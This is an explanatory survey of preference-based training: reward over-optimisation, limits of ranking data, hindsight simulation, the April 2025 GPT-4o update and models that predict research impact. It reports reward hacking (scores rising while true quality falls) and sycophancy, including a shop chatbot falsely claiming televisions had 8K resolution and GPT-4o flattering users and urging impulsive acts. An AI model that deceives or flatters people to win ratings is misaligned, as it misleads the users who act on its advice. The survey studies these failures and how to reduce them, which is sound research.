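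After one pass, the improvement in the true score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's replies. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, and the squeezed one, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow, lowers the correlation with accuracy. Variance and accuracy on the policy's replies rank the other five in the same order, so the experiment can't show which of the two made them effective. Relying on ordinary test pairs is also risky, because the learned model with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own replies.

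High variance isn't enough to train a better model either. In a second experiment, with four public reward models and several policies, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and the true score didn't rise to match. The best reward model differed from policy to policy.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Training a policy too hard against an imperfect reward model can make its replies worse while their scores keep improving, which is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first measured this systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human choices would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model to label pairs of replies and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. They then optimised replies for a proxy's score and scored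 the results with the gold model.

If d is the square root of the KL from the starting policy, these formulas fit the change in the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: d × (α − β × d)

policy training: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors erode them. In best-of-n sampling with α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, the gain peaks at 1 when d is 2, which means choosing from about 150 replies, and returns to zero at d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

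Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and it did not improve the gold score a policy reached at a given distance from its starting point.

Errors in a reward model don't always make quality fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every score does no harm in best-of-n sampling. Random errors can be harmless too. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of quality on average, so quality still rises, but more slowly than the score. Quality falls when the errors are more extreme, or are concentrated in the replies that optimisation favours.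 For example, a reward model that gives higher scores to replies with unchecked web links will push a policy to produce more of those links.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how the best achievable result depends on the amount of data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters. Their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached at any number of replies up to 8,192. This highest score grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

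That is very slow growth. If the pattern continued, it would take about 1.2 billion comparisons to repeat the gain made between 600 and 300,000.

The theory behind it treats reply quality as draws from a bell curve. The best of n draws is at most about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons cover at most 2M replies, so they can support a gain of at most about √(2 ln 2M). A limit of K on the KL divergence separately caps the gain at √(2K). Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let K grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a tighter limit wastes information and a looser one risks over-optimisation.

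The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peaks with noise-free labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, though, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. The researchers added data by increasing the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each, so some of the benefit may come from more varied prompts. They also used the gold score to find each peak, which developers can't do when they don't know the true quality.

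Over-optimisation also occurs in policy training, which Aouad and colleagues didn't do. In one run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%. The scores in that run came from written rubrics, so the problem isn't specific to models of human choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also occurs in methods that train a policy directly on choices, without a separate reward model.

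One remedy for over-optimisation is to collect new comparisons of the policy's latest replies and retrain the reward model. Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of this with small models. Over-optimisation decreased, and keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. But the gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

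Most of these experiments use a larger reward model's score as "true quality". They show what happens when one model imperfectly copies another, but not whether the larger model's score matches what people want or what helps them.

### What rankings leave out

More comparisons and better reward models may not be enough, because a ranking doesn't record how much better one reply is than another. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) argue that this can prevent even roughly optimal results, no matter how many comparisons developers collect or how reliable those comparisons are.

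Here is one of their examples with numbers filled in. A model has three strategies for answering, and three requests look the same to it, so it must use one strategy for all of them. The table gives the value of each strategy on each request, with two possible cases for strategy C:

| Request | A | B | C, first case | C, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
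| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

In both cases, the ranking is A, C, B on the first two requests and B, C, A on the third. But C is the best strategy in the first case and the worst in the second. A method that uses only the rankings can't distinguish the two cases, and more rankings won't help. Standard training on a reward model picks A in both cases, because A wins the most comparisons.

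Zhao and colleagues prove a general version. For any pretrained model and any training method that uses only rankings, there are some values for which the result is worse than the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

The proof assumes that training only selects among strategies the model already has, and that the model can't recognise which strategy suits each request. If the model in the example could recognise this, it would use A for the first two requests and B for the third, for a total of 3, and rankings would be enough to train it to do so. The proof also assumes that each reply has a numerical value and that the goal is the highest average. It covers the worst case, so the loss on real tasks may be much smaller.

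Zhao and colleagues think that reasoning is one place where the loss matters. Stopping to check and revise an answer is often unnecessary but sometimes prevents a serious mistake, much as C loses slightly on two requests and gains a lot on the third. They gave a language model, standing in for an annotator, two correct answers to each of 50 questions, and it usually preferred the one without backtracking. This shows that annotators may penalise caution when it wasn't needed. Since both answers were correct, the experiment didn't test how annotators would treat caution that had prevented a wrong answer.

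One objection is that real choices are noisy, and the Bradley–Terry model uses this noise to measure how strong preferences are. Gölz and colleagues show that the noise can limit how much average value is lost when users disagree. Suppose each user values replies from 0 to 1 and picks a perfect reply over a worthless one 99.3% of the time. Nash learning, a training method that looks for a policy that no alternative beats in a pairwise vote, then guarantees at least about 40% of the best achievable average value, however many options there are. No method can guarantee more if each user makes only one comparison.

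Zhao and colleagues respond that developers would need to know how noise relates to value, and that even under some Bradley–Terry models, choices don't provide enough information. Suppose a reply's value is its worth in Bradley and Terry's original formula. If one request has replies worth 0.9 and 0.1, and another has replies worth 0.09 and 0.01, people will prefer the better reply 90% of the time in both cases. Developers can work out the ratio of the values from these choices, but not that the first request matters ten times as much.

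Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, add that people may be equally consistent about choices of very different importance. For example, nearly everyone will prefer a correctly spelled reply to a misspelled one, and a reply without dangerous medical advice to one with it. Developers also can't observe how consistent people are if they collect only one comparison per pair.

In theory, a few judgments of how strongly people prefer one option to another would help a lot. Zhao and colleagues cite a result that the loss stays within a constant factor if developers can ask for a number of ratings proportional to the squared logarithm of the number of strategies.

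Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one reply with another, for over 25,000 pairs. This took about 6% to 10% longer than asking them to choose between the replies. In a small experiment, Whitfill and Slocum used either the choices or the payments to blend two models that differed on only three prompts, then asked annotators which model they preferred overall. The preferred model had more weight than the other in 90.3% of 401 cases when the blend was based on payments, and in 83.3% when it was based on choices.

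They also trained one full language model on the payments and another on the choices. On new pairs, the two models favoured the reply people preferred about equally often, 51.6% of the time with payments and 51.1% with choices. When each pair was weighted by its payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Ordinary preference accuracy doesn't show this difference because it counts every pair equally. However, the payments were hypothetical, and annotators named them when they read the replies rather than after seeing the consequences.

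## Why a choice may not foretell its consequences

An annotator who picks a reply while reading it can only guess what will come of it. A simple model shows how much such choices can reveal about outcomes. Suppose each option has a strength of preference (how much people like it) and an outcome (how well it turns out), and that across all options the two follow a joint bell curve with correlation c. In a random pair, the preferred option has the better outcome with probability

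P = 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π

with the arcsine in radians. A correlation of 0 gives 50%, a correlation of 0.5 gives 67%, and a correlation of 1 gives 100%.

To see why, let x be the difference in preference between two options and y the difference in outcome, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is also c, so y = c·x + √(1 − c²)·e, where e is noise unrelated to x. If you plot x on one axis and e on the other, every direction from the centre is equally likely. The choice is wrong when x and y have opposite signs, which happens in two opposite wedges of the plot, each measuring arccos(c). When c is 0.5, each wedge covers 60 of the 360 degrees, so the choice is wrong a third of the time.

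A preference model's score is one step further from the outcome. If the score has a correlation of 0.7 with preference, and preference has a correlation of 0.5 with outcome, multiplying the two gives 0.35 for score and outcome:

| Link | Correlation | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Score to preference | 0.7 | 75% |
| Preference to outcome | 0.5 | 67% |
| Score to outcome | 0.35 | 61% |

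Even a perfect preference model would reach only 67% here.

Multiplying the two correlations assumes that, among options people like equally, the score is unrelated to the outcome. Without this assumption, the correlation between score and outcome could be anywhere from −0.27 to 0.97, which means the higher-scored option would have the better outcome in 41% to 92% of pairs. A model could do worse than the 61% that multiplication gives if it has mostly learned people's taste for confident wording, or better if it is more sensitive to correctness than the people were.

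The formula describes random pairs, but the options in many real pairs are closer in preference than that. When c is 0.5, an option that leads in preference by twice the typical gap (two standard deviations of x) has the better outcome 88% of the time, but this falls to 55% when the lead is a tenth as large. The correlation may also be lower among the unusual replies that a policy produces after long training.

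### Many choosers

Pooled choices can predict outcomes better than any one person's choices, because individual errors tend to cancel. Suppose each person's preferences have a correlation of c with the outcome and a correlation of a with any other person's preferences. The average preference of n people then has this correlation with the outcome:

c × √(n / (1 + (n − 1) × a))

With c = 0.3 and a = 0.25, the results are:

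| People | Correlation with the outcome | Better outcome picked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 68% |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 70% |

A preference model trained on many people's choices can therefore predict outcomes better than the people who trained it. Multiplying correlations also gives the wrong answer here. The pooled preference has a correlation of 0.5 with one person's preference, which has a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome. Multiplying these gives 0.15, but the pooled preference's true correlation with the outcome is 0.60. One person's preference is only a noisy copy of the pooled preference, so the calculation has to start from the pooled preference and multiply 0.5 by 0.60 to get that person's correlation of 0.30 with the outcome.

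The ceiling of 0.60 comes from errors that people share, such as a liking for flattery. The formula averages strengths of preference, which votes don't record. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) mentions the well-known complication that majority votes can form a cycle even when no individual's preferences do.

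### Rating advice before and after the outcome

The correlation between preference and outcome also depends on when people choose. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that immediate choices about advice depend on what people expect to happen if they follow it, and that the advice itself influences those expectations. Training on immediate choices therefore rewards a chatbot both for helping people do better and for making them expect to do better.

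One remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has the evaluator choose only after seeing simulated consequences. A language model simulates these after the person has acted on the chatbot's advice. Because the simulator can work without reading the conversation, the chatbot can't improve the simulated result by making false promises. The chatbot could still learn to steer people toward purchases whose simulated results are better than the real ones would be.

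Liang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far ahead an evaluator needs to see. Suppose each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, and the evaluator sees N steps of consequences. The steps that remain unseen can change the difference in value between two courses of action by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 for N = 0, about 3.1 for N = 10, and 0.05 for N = 50. If evaluators choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, their choices approach those of someone who could see all the consequences as N grows. The bound covers only consequences that come too late for evaluators to see, and doesn't limit errors in a simulation.

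### The simulated shop

Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop. A customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot has a table of each product's price and eight features, but the customer can't see it. The customer then buys one product or none. Buying nothing is worth 0, and buying a product without the required feature is worth −1. Buying a suitable product is worth the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when a suitable product was available for $1,000 is worth 0.67.

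No people supplied the training data. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome, and chose between pairs of conversations. It made some choices straight after the purchase decision and others after "partial hindsight", which means limited information about the outcome, such as whether the product met the requirement. The researchers trained a smaller model, Llama 2 7B, on 10,000 choices of one kind or the other, either through a reward model or directly on the choices. Satisfaction in the table runs from −1 to 1:

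| Training | Timing of the choices | Satisfaction | Value to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reward model | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Directly on choices | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Directly on choices | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average value of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable, because no purchase is worth less than −1. A chatbot that told everyone to buy nothing would have done better. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate choices told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none of the three had it.

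The simulation didn't need to be very good. When the small model simulated the outcomes itself, the value with a reward model was 0.12 instead of 0.18. Simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern as the shop simulation.

These results are better evidence about training on outcomes than about ordinary human choices. The information given in hindsight included whether the product met the requirement, which also largely determined the value used to measure success. In practice, a signal so close to the goal will often be unavailable.

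### People in the same shop

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to test two finished chatbots, one trained on immediate choices and the other trained with partial hindsight. Twenty people took part in each of ten shopping scenarios, ten with each chatbot. Participants needed a product that met a certain requirement. They asked about features and prices, and read replies that the chatbot had generated in advance. They then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

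| Measure | Trained on immediate choices | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same first ratings, but their second ratings differed by more than a point. The first rating correlated significantly with the value of the purchase among people who used the other chatbot, but not among people who used the one trained on immediate choices. Training a chatbot to please people can therefore lower the correlation c in the formula at the start, which means c is not a fixed property of human judgment.

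The second rating is still a preference, but the value of the purchase is an outcome. It is a narrow one, since it depends only on the price and one requirement the researchers assigned. The participants also made no real purchases. Even so, the study is unusually direct evidence, because the same people rated the same service before and after learning how the purchase turned out.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

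OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update on 24 and 25 April that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

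Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, gave generally positive results. So did a trial with a small number of users. In such trials, OpenAI typically looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

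OpenAI also used ratings in training the update, adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a shorter statement on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In August, it said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness.

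The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a model within days even though users liked it in a trial. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and several changes happened at once. Neither statement from April and May gives figures from the trial or data on what happened to users who followed the model's advice.

### Voting after use

People can judge some products better if they try them first. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,858 votes cast on Arena in July 2026. For each vote, a user described a website, two anonymous AI models each built a version, and the user voted for one. The sites included games, simulations and shop fronts. The researchers kept only votes cast between one and ten minutes after the sites were finished, with a median of 188 seconds. They count this as time spent using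 the sites, although some users may have spent part of it doing something else.

Gemini 3 Flash, acting as an AI judge, predicted the votes correctly 65.6% of the time when it saw only the code, 67.6% when it also saw a screenshot, and 69.1% when it also saw a recording of an AI agent clicking through the site. Another judge, GPT 5.6 Luna, was no more accurate with the recordings. A reward model trained on 20,160 earlier votes reached 70% to 71% accuracy with recordings, one or two percentage points more than with code alone.

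These gains are small. In a separate experiment with games, a reward model without access to the code was right 64.4% of the time when given only the first frame of a recording, 67.8% with four frames, and 69.3% with all 26. Most of the benefit came from the first moments. These may have been enough to show whether a game worked, or the voters may also have relied on early impressions.

Chi and colleagues found that AI judges caught more faults in games when they played them as well as reading the code. The researchers compiled 412 requirements, such as that the player must be able to stand on platforms, and labelled each as working or broken based on what users had said. A judge that read only the code identified 63.0% of the broken requirements, while one that also played the game identified 71.1%.

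The researchers also trained a small model to build websites, using a reward model that was given either only code or only recordings. With recordings, 11.5% of the sites failed to build, compared with 18.7% with code. A failed build is an outcome rather than a preference, but both versions of the training also penalized failed builds directly, so the results can't be attributed to the votes alone.

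Both reward models learned from votes cast after use, so the comparison shows the benefit of giving the model, rather than the voter, more evidence. Chi and colleagues did not ask users to vote before trying the sites, so their data can't show how often use changed anyone's mind. Users may find a dead button in a few minutes, but they won't learn in that time whether a shop's website brings in customers.

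### Points collected and chances missed

Even when people foresee the consequences of their choices correctly, a model can infer the wrong preferences from those choices. This can happen when people compare stretches of behaviour, such as two short clips of a robot at work. The usual method assumes that people prefer the clip in which the robot collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose instead that people judge how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. They call this shortfall "regret", a technical term that doesn't refer to an emotion.

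Suppose a vehicle on a grid loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps toward the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. It loses two points in each, so the usual method predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. When nothing depends on chance, regret also takes into account where the vehicle ends up:

regret = best total from the start − (points collected + best total from the end)

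| Clip | Best total from the start | Points collected | Best total from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the goal | −5 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Away from the goal | −5 | −2 | −7 | 4 |

Putting the difference in regret into the logistic function gives a 98% chance that a person prefers the clip in which the vehicle approaches the goal.

The usual method also has trouble learning the points from choices. If both clips have the same number of steps, adding two points to every step doesn't change the method's predictions. But it turns a loss of one point per step into a gain of one, so a vehicle trained on those points would avoid the goal to keep collecting them. A method based on regret doesn't have this problem, because the extra points also change which behaviour is best.

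Knox and colleagues tested whether points collected or regret better explains people's choices. They taught participants the rules of a delivery game with coins, roadblocks and a destination worth 50 points, then showed them pairs of three-step clips to choose between. After the researchers removed participants who had misunderstood the game, 50 people and 1,812 choices remained. The average loss on held-out choices was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for points collected and 0.57 for regret. Regret fits better, but neither predicts individual choices well. A model that assigned a probability of 57% to every choice people actually made would have about the same loss as the regret model.

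With several hundred choices or more, the researchers could learn to play nearly perfectly under either assumption. With about 18 to 90, assuming regret succeeded more often. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why the usual method often works even if people choose by regret. The "reward" it learns for an action is then the action's regret with the sign reversed. The best action in every position gets 0 and the others get less, so collecting as much of this "reward" as possible still leads to the best behaviour. Estimation errors can prevent this. For example, if the estimates around a loop add up to more than 0, the vehicle may collect more "reward" by circling forever.

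The distinction largely disappears when people compare single, complete replies, which is how developers train most chatbots. It matters more for long conversations and for agents that carry out tasks in many steps.

### Good decisions and good luck

Regret and results can also favor different actions when chance is involved, which limits the usefulness of hindsight. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that loses 10 points half the time and wins some amount the other half. People who judge consistently by results will prefer a win to the safe action, and the safe action to a loss, whether a win pays 9 points or 11. Their choices therefore can't show whether a win pays more than 10, the amount needed to make the gamble worth taking. People who judge the decision itself would prefer the gamble at 11 points even when it loses, and the safe action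 at 9 even when the gamble wins. Their choices do show which action is better, but only if they can work that out themselves.

Developers can influence which way people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make participants in the delivery game choose as one of the two assumptions predicts. They displayed each clip's points or regret, taught participants to calculate one or the other, or only changed the question. Some participants saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?"

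| Method | People per group | Moved choices toward points collected? | Moved choices toward regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figures | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching, then choosing in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching, then choosing in a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant change |

Showing people the figures isn't practical, because a developer who knew them wouldn't need to ask anyone. The other methods are practical, but they were tested on small groups. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out. People who hadn't been taught to calculate regret also tended to choose by it already, which left less room for change.

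A further experiment added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. The researchers asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping they would consider both the points collected and where the vehicle ended up, even if by luck. The question had no significant effect in that direction but significantly shifted choices toward regret. A developer who rewords a question may therefore unintentionally change what the choices measure.

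## Predicting the later fate of research

Reviewers judge papers and proposals months or years before citations and experimental results are available, so research is a good place to check whether early judgments predict outcomes. Several recent papers report that a model has learned "scientific taste" or "research preferences", but the models learned from very different records, few of which contain human choices.

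*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models on citation counts. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) used the standing of the journals that published the articles. *ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model first on peer reviews and then on citations. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined language models' judgments with a few choices from each researcher. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) chose experiments using language models that had no special training for the task.

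| Study | Training labels | What the model predicted | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Citations | Citations of newer papers; reviewers' ratings | Outcome to outcome; outcome to judgment |
| Gong and colleagues | Tier of the journal | Tier of the journal | Human selection to human selection |
| Rasool and colleagues, first stage | Reviews and ratings | Citations | Human judgment to outcome |
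| Rasool and colleagues, second stage | Citations | Citations | Outcome to outcome |
| Fan and colleagues | Language models' judgments, plus 15 choices per researcher | The researcher's other choices; which proposals users explored | Mostly choice to choice |
| Foster and colleagues | None | Test scores of experiments | No training on choices |

### Learning from citations

Tong and colleagues built their training data from 2.1 million papers posted to the preprint site arXiv up to the end of 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, and labelled the one with more citations as preferred. The difference had to be at least eight citations and at least 30% of the higher count, so 20 against 12 qualified but 30 against 22 didn't. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

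The resulting models, called SciJudge, take the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, write out their reasoning, and predict which paper will have more citations. In one example, SciJudge compared a paper on a method for optimising language models with a paper, published a week later, on a method for generating training data. It correctly picked the first, partly on the grounds that optimisation algorithms stay useful for longer than data pipelines.

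The table gives the accuracy of the largest of the newer models, which has 30 billion parameters:

| Test | Pairs | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations of 2025 papers | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Only papers from September to December 2025 | 194 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Reviewers' ratings at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention, such as news and social media | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
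| Citations of biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The papers from late 2025 appeared after the developer released the underlying model, so its training data can't have included their reception. SciJudge evidently learned something that holds for new papers. But in each 2025 pair, one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, and closer pairs would be harder. Position-swap scoring also counts contradictory verdicts as errors, so part of each gain may come from greater consistency. If every 2025 pair the untrained model missed was a contradictory verdict, half credit for those pairs would raise its score to 86%. The trained model's score would also rise, by an unknown amount.

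A model might also predict citations by guessing which laboratory wrote a paper. To check this, Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same computer science professor, subfield and quarter of the year. They also compared papers on similar topics, as measured by text embeddings. Across two tests and two model sizes, training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points. The first test doesn't fully control for reputation, because a professor's papers can have different co-authors.

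SciJudge learned from citations and then predicted reviewers' ratings of ICLR papers. This result suggests that well-reviewed and well-cited papers have features in common, but it doesn't show how well ratings predict citations. The pairs were also unusually clear-cut, because Tong and colleagues kept only papers in the top and bottom 10% of ratings each year, after removing those whose reviewers were less confident or disagreed more. The median gap between the two papers in a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale.

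### Learning from journals' decisions

Gong and colleagues used journal publication, rather than pairwise choices, as their record of human selection. In eight social sciences, experts sorted journals into four tiers. The researchers reduced articles from those journals to short pitches that gave the research question and theoretical framing, without the methods, results, authors or journal. They trained language models on about 2,100 to 5,600 pitches per field to predict the tier of the journal that published each article.

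On articles published after June 2025, the best model in each field had an accuracy ranging from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for guessing. In management, the best trained model scored 59.2%, while 48 journal editors and editorial board members averaged 36.2% individually. Their majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, excluding ties. Eleven leading language models without the training averaged 31.1%.

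The untrained models did much better at comparing two pitches than at naming a pitch's tier. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them at naming tiers (38.8%), picked the pitch from the higher tier in 77.3% of 300 pairs. A trained model got 84.3%, compared with 76.0% before training. Much of the untrained models' difficulty therefore seems to come from deciding where one tier ends and the next begins, which a comparison doesn't require.

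The editors were also at a disadvantage because they normally see the whole manuscript and didn't get thousands of labelled pitches to learn from. The result shows that a field's past decisions contain a pattern that individual editors don't reproduce well from a pitch.

The main experiments used the journal's tier as the label and didn't test whether higher-tier articles replicated, drew more citations or changed anyone's practice, so they don't show that the pattern predicts later outcomes. All the pitches came from published articles, so the models never had to identify an idea that failed to reach publication. An article's framing may also reflect changes that reviewers at a leading journal demanded.

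Editors' standards also change over time. A management model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 was right about 46.7% of the new articles, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles. The model trained on the older articles predicted the top tier about 50% too often, which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising competition for places in journals.

### From reviewers' judgments to citations

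Rasool and colleagues collected 19,317 machine-learning papers from OpenReview, a site that publishes conference submissions and their reviews. They found 2,365 papers that a conference had rejected and that later appeared elsewhere, and kept these for testing.

ReviewGuard is a 7-billion-parameter language model trained in two stages. In the first, it learned to write reviews and ratings from 16,861 papers, without any citation data. In the second, it rated 5,567 other papers, all of them accepted, and received a higher reward the closer each rating came to a target. The target was the paper's citation count divided by five, with a maximum of 10 for papers with 50 or more citations. The model also earned a bonus when it gave a rating of at least 7 to a paper with more than 150 citations.

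The table gives rank correlations with citations, which are 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. It also gives average ratings for the top and bottom tenths of the 1,000 most-cited papers in the test set:

| Source of the ratings | Correlation, 1,000 most-cited papers | Correlation, 218 papers first public after June 2024 | Average rating, most-cited tenth | Average rating, least-cited tenth |
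|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference reviewers | 0.492 | 0.392 | 5.32 | 5.06 |
| Model trained on reviews only | 0.681 | 0.601 | 5.89 | 4.98 |
| ReviewGuard | 0.776 | 0.651 | 6.48 | 5.37 |

The middle row is the most relevant to transfer, because that model learned only from human reviews and still predicted citations better than the reviewers' own ratings did. The same language model without this training had a correlation of just 0.38. The trained model may have done better than the reviewers because it pools reviews of thousands of papers, which cancels some of the noise in individual ratings. Further training on citations added a smaller gain. The experiment used ratings and written reviews rather than pairwise choices, but it does test whether a model trained on human judgment can predict a later outcome.

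The reviewers' reported correlation with citations, 0.492, is hard to reconcile with their average ratings, though. If ratings and citations were jointly normal, a correlation of 0.492 would mean that the higher-rated paper also has more citations in about two-thirds of pairs. But the reviewers' average ratings barely differ between the most-cited and least-cited tenths of papers, and show no steady trend across the tenths in between. If individual papers' ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, averages this flat would imply a correlation below 0.1. The reviewers may therefore have been much worse at predicting citations than 0.492 suggests. The model trained on reviews shows a clearer trend, which supports its advantage over the reviewers.

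Another problem is that Rasool and colleagues selected the 1,000 papers by their later citations, which no editor could do at the time of review. On all 2,365 papers, ReviewGuard's correlation falls to 0.612. The researchers attribute the drop to noise among papers with few citations, which is plausible because the other 1,365 papers have six citations or fewer, and the difference between two and four citations may be mostly luck. But ReviewGuard's correlation on a random fifth of the full set was 0.79. A random sample of that size should be within a few hundredths of 0.612, so the gap needs an explanation.

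The reviewers rated the rejected submission, but the citations went to a later version, which the authors may have improved in response to the reviews. Rasool and colleagues didn't systematically compare the two versions.

Even a high correlation may be of limited use to an editor. Of the 211 test papers with at least 29 citations, reviewers rated three at 7 or higher, and ReviewGuard rated 20 that high. A separate test used 91 rejected papers, 20 of which had at least 29 citations. ReviewGuard's nine highest-rated papers included three of those 20, while nine papers picked at random would include about two on average.

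Reviewers' ratings were even less informative about citations among accepted papers, partly because accepted papers have similar ratings. For the 1,000 most-cited accepted papers, the correlation between ratings and citations was 0.18. ReviewGuard's correlation was 0.427, but it had trained on those papers.

### What citations measure

Citations are a convenient outcome to predict because they exist for millions of papers and reflect the work of thousands of researchers, without anyone having to ask for their opinions. But a citation count doesn't record why one paper cites another, and the reason may have little to do with quality.

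Reviewers gave the paper on MMBench, a test for AI models that handle images and text, an average score of 5.25, and the conference rejected it. ReviewGuard rated the paper 7.70, and it was later cited 1,618 times. Researchers who use a benchmark normally cite it, so the count largely measures use. Use is valuable, but it isn't the same as originality or rigour, and a good theoretical paper may never have so many users.

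Fields also differ in size and citation habits. When Rasool and colleagues replaced raw citation counts with each paper's rank within its research area and year, ReviewGuard's correlation on the 1,000 papers fell from 0.776 to 0.729, and the reviewers' from 0.492 to 0.461. Differences between areas therefore explain only a small part of the result. But the researchers used five broad areas, so papers on a fashionable topic within one of them would still have an advantage.

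Gong and colleagues object that citations depend on the prestige of the journal and the authors' connections, which makes it hard to use citations to test reviewers' foresight. A high rating can get a paper into a prominent conference, where more people read and cite it, so ratings could predict citations even if reviewers had no insight into quality. Studying rejected papers reduces this problem because none of them benefited from acceptance at the first conference, but it doesn't remove the problem because the papers later appeared in places of differing prestige.

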